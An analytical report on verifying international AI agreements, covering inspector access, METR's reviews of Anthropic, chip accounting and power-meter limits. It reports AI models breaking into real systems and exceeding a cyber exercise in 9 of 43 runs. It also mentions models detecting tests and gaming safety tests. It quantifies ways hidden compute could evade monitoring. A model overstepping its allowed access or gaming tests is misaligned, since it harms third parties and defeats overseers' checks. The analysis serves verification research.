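The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. From 1995 to 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets.

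The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Both complaints had some basis. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and destroy it quickly, and the same equipment can also make vaccines. Inspectors could have learned a lot about a drug company or a biodefence laboratory without being able to show that it had done nothing wrong.

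Rejection kept all those secrets safe, and the remaining checks are national intelligence, annual reports that members exchange but nobody verifies, and a right to complain to the UN Security Council. Russia used that right in October 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but the council voted down its proposal for an investigation. Help Net Security attributes the long deadlock over verification to the number of parties involved, the spread of research capability and the overlap between civilian and military uses, and all three apply to AI.

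### What carries over to AI models

Several of these methods depend on physical facts that do not hold for a file of weights:

| Method | Why it works | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a running total of submarine fuel | Each kilogram of uranium is in only one place | To chips, but not to weights, because anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Sampling at a suspected chemical site | Traces often survive several days of cleaning | Poorly, because an operator can delete or replace files within the 108 hours |
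| Reading neutrons through a canister | Warheads emit radiation | To large training runs, which use a lot of power, but not to weights |
| Comparing a warhead with a reference | Both sides accept the reference as genuine | To unchanged copies of a model, but not to retrained ones |

Paragraph 14 is a poor precedent for exempting the original Model M from inspection. A navy that withdraws uranium removes it from the civilian site, and inspectors could follow it only into a submarine. But when a defence ministry takes a copy of Model M, the original stays in the company's data centre. A government might reasonably cite paragraph 14 to protect the copy. Returning the copy would not prove that the ministry no longer had the model, because it could have made others.

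The similar missile stage is the closest parallel to a base model shared by civilian and military versions, because in each case a government wants to protect one product that shares a major component with another. But the Soviet stages only looked alike, whereas an unaltered military copy of Model M is the same file. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart because they could measure the number of warheads from outside. Most of what makes an AI system military is not in the base model, and no detector can measure it from outside. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no comparable physical test for harmful behaviour. Even a successful check would soon go out of date. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that software is so easy to modify that inspectors could hardly be sure which model a piece of military equipment was using.

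The comparison with the INF Treaty also fails in a way that makes the AI inspectors' work easier. The treaty banned one missile and allowed the other, so inspectors had to tell them apart. A limit on all large training runs would apply to the component that civilian and military systems share, as if missile inspectors only had to check the factory that made the first stages.

For AI, that factory is a data centre. Based on the power figures given earlier, Model M's 100,000 chips would need around 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average. A company can't easily hide that demand for 90 days. But a few servers may be enough to run the finished model on a classified network, so methods that rely on buildings and power are much better suited to the training run than to the military version.

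Comparison with a reference is the nuclear technique that software can most easily improve on. Cryptographic fingerprints already show whether two files are identical, without neutrons or a trusted detector. An article in Lawfare describes methods for proving that someone ran an agreed program on private data and reported the correct result. In principle, these could let inspectors learn a test score without seeing the model. Inspectors would still have to agree on what to test for. A warhead passes if it matches a genuine one, but there is no reference copy of a safe model to compare Model M with. A fingerprint also can't show that a retrained model is nearly the same as the original, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely.

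Baker is fairly optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to large training runs. States have accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, which suggests they might accept them near AI chips. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, and by Baker's rough estimate, inspections of AI chips would cost about the same or less. Baker's optimism depends on secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and those methods are not ready. Baker also acknowledges that governments give AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they may tolerate less expense and intrusion.

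The START treaty of 1991 let either side suspend most verification in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let a government borrow civilian chips during a border crisis without showing a rival how many it needed. But a cheat could also use the clause as an excuse to stop inspections, so negotiators would probably want to limit how long a suspension could last and have inspectors account for the chips afterwards.

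Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers admitted inspectors to intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones. This supports starting with civilian training runs and leaving classified networks until later. Iraq shows the danger of stopping there, since it did its secret work next to buildings it had declared. Correcting that weakness was slow because each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and many had not yet done so when Baker wrote. An AI agreement could avoid some of that delay if its members could extend inspectors' powers by vote.

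Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, reach a similar view of who should inspect. Bilateral treaties relied on the two parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and shows what states agreed to, which is not necessarily what worked best.

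Their most useful proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Challenge inspections have gone unused, and this would remove one political obstacle, the need for one state to accuse another. Classified data centres would be difficult to fit into this system. If they were exempt, a state could cheat there, but if they were included, ordinary military activity might trigger inspections that the government would refuse.

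They also identify two practical problems that were less severe for earlier inspectorates. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so fast that inspectors might have to revise their methods every 6 to 24 months.

Panda and McKeon think that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same for AI. But they advise researchers to have the technical work ready before governments want it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. By 1988 they still had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. That year, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites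 and measured explosions together. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with a new protocol that included on-site measurement.

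## Can different levels of access satisfy inspectors and protect secrets?

An agreement could protect secrets by limiting what inspectors may access, or by choosing inspectors whom the host government trusts with more access. AI companies already do both when they let outside evaluators examine their models, so there is some evidence of how this works, at least for commercial secrets.

### What an inspector can touch

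With question access, an inspector types in prompts and reads the answers. The developer may leave the safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, or switch them off so that the inspector sees what the model would otherwise refuse to do.

Internal access also lets the inspector measure activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers a language model computes as it responds to a prompt. Researchers can sometimes tell from these whether the model is treating the prompt as a test. The weights stay on the developer's computers.

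With full access, the inspector holds the weights and the records of the training run, such as job logs, code and saved snapshots.

A developer doesn't have to grant these levels in order. An inspector could establish the size of Model M's training run from the training records alone, but would learn almost nothing about the run by only asking the model questions, even though the answers would reveal a lot about its abilities.

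The table shows what four kinds of inspector could establish at each level. The "four claims" are the size of the run, its data and methods, the origin of the weights, and what the model can do.

| Who inspects | Question access | Internal access | Weights and training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | What the released version does with its safeguards on, but nothing about unreleased versions | Possible only if the company publishes the weights | Published weights allow unlimited testing, but don't show how much computing power produced them |
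| Vetted private evaluators | Dangerous abilities, if the developer switches the safeguards off | Signs that the model behaves differently under test | All four claims, but outsiders see the conclusions and little of the evidence |
| Security-cleared national officials | Results on secret tests, such as breaking into protected networks | Whether a weakness also affects the military version, if they can examine both | All four claims, plus changes to the military version, but a rival has only the officials' word |
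| A panel trusted by rival states | Whether the model passes tests that both sides agreed on, but not whether it is the real Model M | Stronger evidence on the same tests | All four claims, to both governments, with the greatest risk of theft |

Greater access gives the inspector better evidence, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the inspector.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, probably has the best-documented access of any private evaluator. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, part of which was not public. Anthropic could have vetoed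 the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

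Withheld information mattered more in November, when METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

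Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where redactions mattered, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

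Some of the effect of the hidden evidence can be measured. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

Looking only at released models could also mislead. Mowshowitz points out that someone who did so could conclude that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. With access to the private material, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed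 the company's own early-warning threshold.

The most encouraging detail for a limit on training runs is that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It was able to do this using records and interviews, without access to any model weights.

Outside scrutiny also turned up errors. METR (2026) noticed that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Anthropic found a larger error while collecting records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other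 cases as serious.

If a company acting in good faith can overlook relevant records, a dishonest one could leave them out deliberately. Inspectors would need an independent way to check that the records were complete, such as the chip accounting described earlier.

### What carries over to military secrets

METR's terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to Сизов's report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the company has given up its veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions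 only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Negotiators could borrow much of this. For Model M, the fixed categories might be military users' identities, the questions they type in, and any training data from the defence ministry. Inspectors would be allowed to report that a redaction had prevented them from reaching a conclusion. A government that hid too much would then receive a published finding of "unable to verify" instead of "compliant".

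Other parts depend on the secrets being commercial. Anthropic can choose to show METR a trade secret, but it has no authority to share classified information, and an evaluator without a security clearance could not legally see it. Even a list of what the government withheld might reveal too much. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without giving away what they protected, and a ministry might object to a line reading "logs of use by submarine command" for the same reason.

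Companies and defence ministries also have different motives for admitting inspectors. Anthropic invited METR in because it wanted the public to believe its account of the risks, and the companies that signed a White House accord on superintelligence have also pledged to work with outside evaluators. A defence ministry gains little from a reputation for openness. Employee-like access would not extend to the classified network anyway, since Anthropic's own employees cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude there.

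Commercial secrecy would also keep inspectors from information that has little military sensitivity. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The developer might therefore resist disclosing Model M's total training compute more strongly than the ministry would. Giving inspectors the figure in confidence would probably resolve the developer's objection.

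### Officials with security clearances

The British government already tests closed American models. In 2026 its AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is about as close as any foreign state has publicly come to inspecting a model with obvious military value. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

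AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer leaves the connection on by default. The incident was between allies and ended with two public investigations. If inspectors from a rival state had run the same tests on Model M, the host might have mistaken the result for a cyberattack.

The secrecy terms behind AISI's access are less well documented than METR's. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary arrangements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The government decides what CAISI may tell the public, as the June pause on its reviews showed.

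Officials with security clearances can run tests that nobody else can. From 2024, for example, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, tested Claude in a Top Secret environment to see whether it would reveal weapons information. They could compare its answers with facts that private evaluators are not allowed to know. But a good set of questions about nuclear secrets is sensitive too, so outsiders cannot repeat such a test. Nor can they repeat the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409.

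In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes an outside check on those tests. The NSA director both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

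Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. The extra assessment would take time and money, which Liu considers manageable.

Liu's plan is a sensible improvement to the American system. It would make the assessors independent of Anthropic or OpenAI but not of the Pentagon, which would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. A foreign government worried that Washington and a developer were cheating together would find an assessor from a Pentagon-sponsored laboratory hardly more convincing than an NSA official.

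*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent auditing. An audit goes further than a report because the auditor checks the company's account against the underlying evidence, as METR did with the survey. Rival states, however, disagree about what counts as "independent".

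### Whom would a rival believe?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a rival state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Model M broke the agreed limit. An inspector then reports that it did not. If p is the rival's initial doubt, h is the chance that the inspector is honest, and d is the chance that an honest inspector would have caught a violation, the doubt that remains is

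p(1 − hd) / [p(1 − hd) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that a dishonest inspector always reports compliance and that nobody makes false accusations. If d is 90 per cent and the inspector is an official of the host state, whom the rival gives only a 20 per cent chance of being honest, a report of compliance lowers the rival's doubt from 30 per cent to 26. Giving the official deeper access, so that d rises to 99 per cent, still leaves the doubt at about 26 per cent.

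If the rival thinks the inspector is 90 per cent likely to be honest, its doubt falls to 7.5 per cent, and the deeper access lowers it to 4.5 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.) Giving a state's own cleared officials more access therefore does little to reassure a rival, however thorough the officials are, unless the rival already trusts them.

The Chinese government would probably not consider METR neutral. METR is American and lists partnerships with Britain's AISI and the leading American AI companies, which have given it free use of their models. It also belongs to a consortium run by an American government institute. None of this suggests that its findings are biased, but a Chinese official would have to explain at home why China should rely on them.

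Joint panels avoid the problem by including experts from both sides, so each government hears from someone it chose. Argentina and Brazil have done this since 1991, when they created a shared agency to check their nuclear programmes. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. The two countries were already reconciling, so the precedent is weaker for rivals who still plan for war with each other. A joint panel also gives the rival's expert access to Model M, which is what the defence ministry wanted to prevent. The agreement would also need a rule for handling disagreements among panel members. Liu's point about the NSA applies here too, since a panel that wrote the tests should not also make the final decision on whether a state had passed.

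Inspectors from third states might be easier for the host to accept. But few countries outside the United States and China have many people who can audit a training run of this size. Britain does, but it is an American ally. Existing nuclear and chemical agreements let states reject individual inspectors, and an AI agreement could do the same, perhaps with a limit on how many each state may reject so that no state could exclude everyone competent.

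Another option is to publish the conclusions and protect the methods. METR's November assessment is a fair test of this, and METR was uneasy about the result, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Redactions don't cause this problem in every review. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions except where it said so.

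How well different levels of access work depends on whether both sides agree on how to measure what is being inspected. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test only because it learned to pass during training. Two honest experts could disagree about the same secret evidence, so a rival would learn little from a bare verdict. A rival could learn more from a total in FLOP, because both sides can agree beforehand how to count it.

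Some people would give up most of the secrecy. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Each country would let the other see essentially everything its AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment those researchers can run, including fine-tuning (giving a model further training).

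Plan A would leave rivals with few doubts about Model M's training. It would also let them fine-tune the base model into something close to the ministry's military version, lacking only whatever that version had learned from classified data. A government would accept this only if it believed an unchecked race was more dangerous than losing its lead.

### Inspectors who leak or spy

Anyone who holds secrets about several AI companies is a good target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a digital key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An international inspectorate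 with access to Model M would attract better-equipped attackers.

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit what any one person can leak. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This works against gossip and carelessness, and reduces what a single dishonest employee could take. It does less against a foreign intelligence service with an officer on the team, because that officer would be given access.

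Keeping the weights on the developer's computers prevents an inspector from taking the model, but not from remembering a training method or noticing which staff are working on military projects. The developer could also spy on the inspector. If an inspector works on a company laptop, as METR's researchers at Anthropic do, the company might see which files they open and which tests they prepare. A hostile developer could use that information to hide evidence or train a model to pass the tests.

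These dangers would probably make an international inspection much more formal than METR's. Company staff would answer agreed questions with a government minder present, and inspectors would bring equipment that both sides had examined. The inspectors would need better records to make up for losing the casual conversations with researchers that helped METR interpret Anthropic's records.

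## Can summary figures show that a training run followed the rules?

Summary reporting gives trusted inspectors only totals or yes-or-no answers instead of access to the records. A government could report how many chips it has without saying what each one is doing, or how large a training run was without handing over the code.

At least one AI company already publishes figures like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators are supposed to monitor the same figures. A state that joined an agreement would probably have to report something more like this:

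| Figure | What it helps to establish | How inspectors could check it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How much computing the country could do | Visits, sales records, location checks | Reserves for a crisis |
| Chip-hours by type of work | Whether enough time went missing for a forbidden run | Reruns of a sample, network and power readings | How much computing the armed forces use |
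| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Meters | When activity suddenly rises |
| Size of each large run | Whether the run stayed under the limit | Comparison with chips, dates and utilisation | The pace of development |
| Test scores | What the model can do | Repeating the tests | What the military version can probably do |

(A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

### Counting the chips

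The other figures are of little use if the chip count is wrong. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes tracking more practical. A search for large buildings could miss a forbidden run split across several small data centres.

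Inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could also report their location, which would make many visits unnecessary. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. This reveals only the chip's general area, so a defence ministry might prefer it to a visit. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different device reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

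Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips like the ones that trained Model M, and an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If the state hid another 10,000 chips, only 2 per cent of its declared total, those chips could reach the limit in about 290 days.

### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can use chip accounting, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At Model M's speed and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. All 500,000 chips provide 1,080 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 94 per cent of those hours to rule out such a run.

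The most convincing check is to rerun part of the declared work, but this requires a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The alternative is to classify the work from outside, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. They doubt this would be reliable against a state trying to disguise its work. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. MIRI explains that inspectors could then learn which patterns of power and traffic go with harmless work.

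Research since then supports the doubts about power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden computing a perfect power meter would fail to rule out, assuming that the declared work really took place. They express the answer as a share of what the machine could do at full speed, and they measured it on Nvidia's A100 chips:

- In the worst case the share was 1.16. (It can exceed one because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others.)
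- An operator who set out to deceive the meter could hide at least 0.41.
- With the most extra checks, including reruns of the declared work, the share fell to 0.059.

If the same 0.059 share applied to all 500,000 of a country's chips, the meter could miss up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the limit of 10^26. The figure would differ for other chips, but power readings alone can't show that a country with many chips stayed below the limit.

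*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. In some of its recordings, the operator hid training inside work declared as answering users' requests, the kind of cheating inspectors would worry about most.

### How many chips can stay closed?

Now suppose that the state closes off 10 per cent of its chips, or 50,000, because they do classified work. At Model M's speed and utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and would pass the limit after about 58 days. The state could publish accurate figures for the other 450,000 chips and still break the agreement.

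The largest uninspected share that rules out a forbidden run is

u = L / (N × r × U × T)

L is the limit in FLOP, N the number of declared chips, r the peak rate of each chip, U the utilisation, and T the length in seconds of the longest run the inspectors want to rule out. With L = 10^26, N = 500,000, r = 10^15 and U = 0.4, the result for a 90-day run is 6.4 per cent of the declared chips, or about 32,000. For a one-year run, it is 1.6 per cent, or about 7,900.

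Under the formula, the number of chips that can safely stay closed does not grow with the size of a country's stock, so a treaty that let each country keep a flat percentage closed would favour the largest states. Ten per cent of 5 million chips is 500,000, enough to reach the limit in under six days. Negotiators would do better to fix the total closed computing capacity and revise the number of chips as they become faster. Raising the assumed utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the safe number for a 90-day run from about 32,000 chips to 26,000.

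Negotiators would also have to choose T, and no choice is completely safe. A state with 1,000 closed chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in nearly eight years. It probably wouldn't try, because its competitors would have better chips and methods long before then. A more realistic danger is that two allies would each keep 30,000 chips closed and use them together.

These limits assume that inspectors can account for every hour on the open chips, which they can't. The hours on closed chips and the unexplained hours on open chips must together stay within 69 million chip-hours. If the state closed 20,000 chips, they would use up 43 million of those hours in 90 days, and inspectors could leave only about 2.5 per cent of the time on the other 480,000 chips unexplained. So a government that wants to close a larger share of its chips has to accept closer checks on its civilian data centres.

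### Slower links and sealed meters

A defence ministry might reply that it needs far more than 7,900 chips for classified work and does not intend to train a large model. It could support the second claim by making the closed chips unsuitable for large training runs.

Scher and Thiergart consider limiting communication between groups of chips an especially promising way to do so. When many chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange large amounts of data to correct the weights, whereas sending a chatbot's answers takes very little data. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but allow only a little data in or out of each group. The 50,000 closed chips would form about 390 groups. A single group working alone at Model M's speed would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

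Such a limit would let the ministry run its version of Model M and keep its queries secret, because inspectors would not need to see any code. But it would slow retraining. The week of extra training on 1,000 chips described earlier would take one group nearly eight weeks. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables and switches, probably before the classified work began and again after major repairs. The traffic monitor proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* might later show that each group had stayed under the limit.

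The main weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train models across chips with slower connections. Scher and Thiergart list such distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. A limit that blocks large runs today might not block them in a few years. MIRI suggests chips that can run models but not train them. Existing chips specialised for running models would not be enough, because a determined state might still manage to train on them.

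A sealed meter could also measure activity at the closed site and show only whether it stayed below an agreed level. The simplest kind would be a power meter. Figures from Kimpson and colleagues imply that a deceptive operator with 50,000 chips could hide at least 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the limit. With the most extra checks, the hidden amount could be no more than 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. But those checks include rerunning the declared work, the check a classified site would be least willing to allow. The meter would be more useful at a site that kept most of its chips idle for emergencies, because work is easier to hide at a busy site.

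A meter closer to the chip could be more precise. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor for each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The processor's casing might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In principle, the processor could keep its snapshots inside the casing and release only a yes-or-no answer. The two sides would still face the same trust problem as the designers of sealed nuclear detectors.

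### What totals give away

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors may choose the questions. They could ask whether more than 250,000 of 500,000 chips were busy on a particular day, then, if the answer was no, whether more than 125,000 were, and keep halving the range. Nineteen questions would be enough to find the exact number. An agreement therefore has to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

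Totals have the same weakness. If inspectors received one 90-day total ending on Monday and another ending on Tuesday, the two would differ only by the day dropped and the day added. A rival could compare many such totals and work out when activity rose. Fixed reporting periods that do not overlap would prevent this.

The aim is minimal disclosure, meaning that a check should reveal as little as possible beyond whether the state complied. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. A national reporting system would be much harder to test for leakage because its figures would accumulate for years.

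Rounding is a simple way to reduce the leakage while still exposing a violation. In the earlier border crisis, the state borrowed 270,000 chip-days from civilian work. If it had to report the unexplained time on its open chips over 90 days, rounded to the nearest million chip-days, the borrowing would appear as zero. A forbidden run, which would add about 2.9 million chip-days, would appear as 3 million.

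This works because the forbidden run is more than ten times the size of the secret. It also depends on rounding only once, after adding everything up. If ten sites each rounded their own total, a state could divide the forbidden run equally among them. Each site would have about 290,000 unexplained chip-days and would report zero. Rounding every week would hide the run in the same way.

Delaying reports protects different information. A report that arrives three months after a crisis cannot help a rival during it, though a detailed one would still show how fast the government can mobilise chips. Delay also means that inspectors learn of a violation later. A run on 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP after 29 days. If the state reported every 90 days and had another 30 days to prepare the report, inspectors would hear about the run on day 120. By then the developer could have finished a model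 as large as Model M and copied it. Daley writes that detection at this stage provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

A secure computer could reduce this conflict. Each day the operator would publish a cryptographic commitment to its records, and the computer would compare the running total with the limit. Inspectors would see the records only after the delay, but would receive an alarm on the day the total crossed the limit. If the total never crossed it, the daily results would reveal almost nothing beyond that fact. This would still work only if the records were accurate and neither side could tamper with the computer.

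### Can one number measure a model's abilities?

Better methods can weaken a limit on FLOP, so an agreement might also need a measure closer to ability. OpenAI proposed one on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To measure it, a tester gives the base model a text it has never seen and checks how much probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

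loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values mean better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

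Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the proposal on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

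Perplexity has an advantage for a model that the armed forces also use. Testers measure it on the base model, before most of the changes that would make a military version different, and the result is a single number. That number does reveal how strong the military version's starting model was. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

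Perplexity also reflects improvements that a FLOP limit does not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Companies can also shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. And if an agreement limited only loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

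Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The Japanese news site oaoage lists their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index, on which higher is better:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

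Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with equally good base models improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that ratio held generally, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for closed models, or once a limit gave companies a reason to concentrate on later training.

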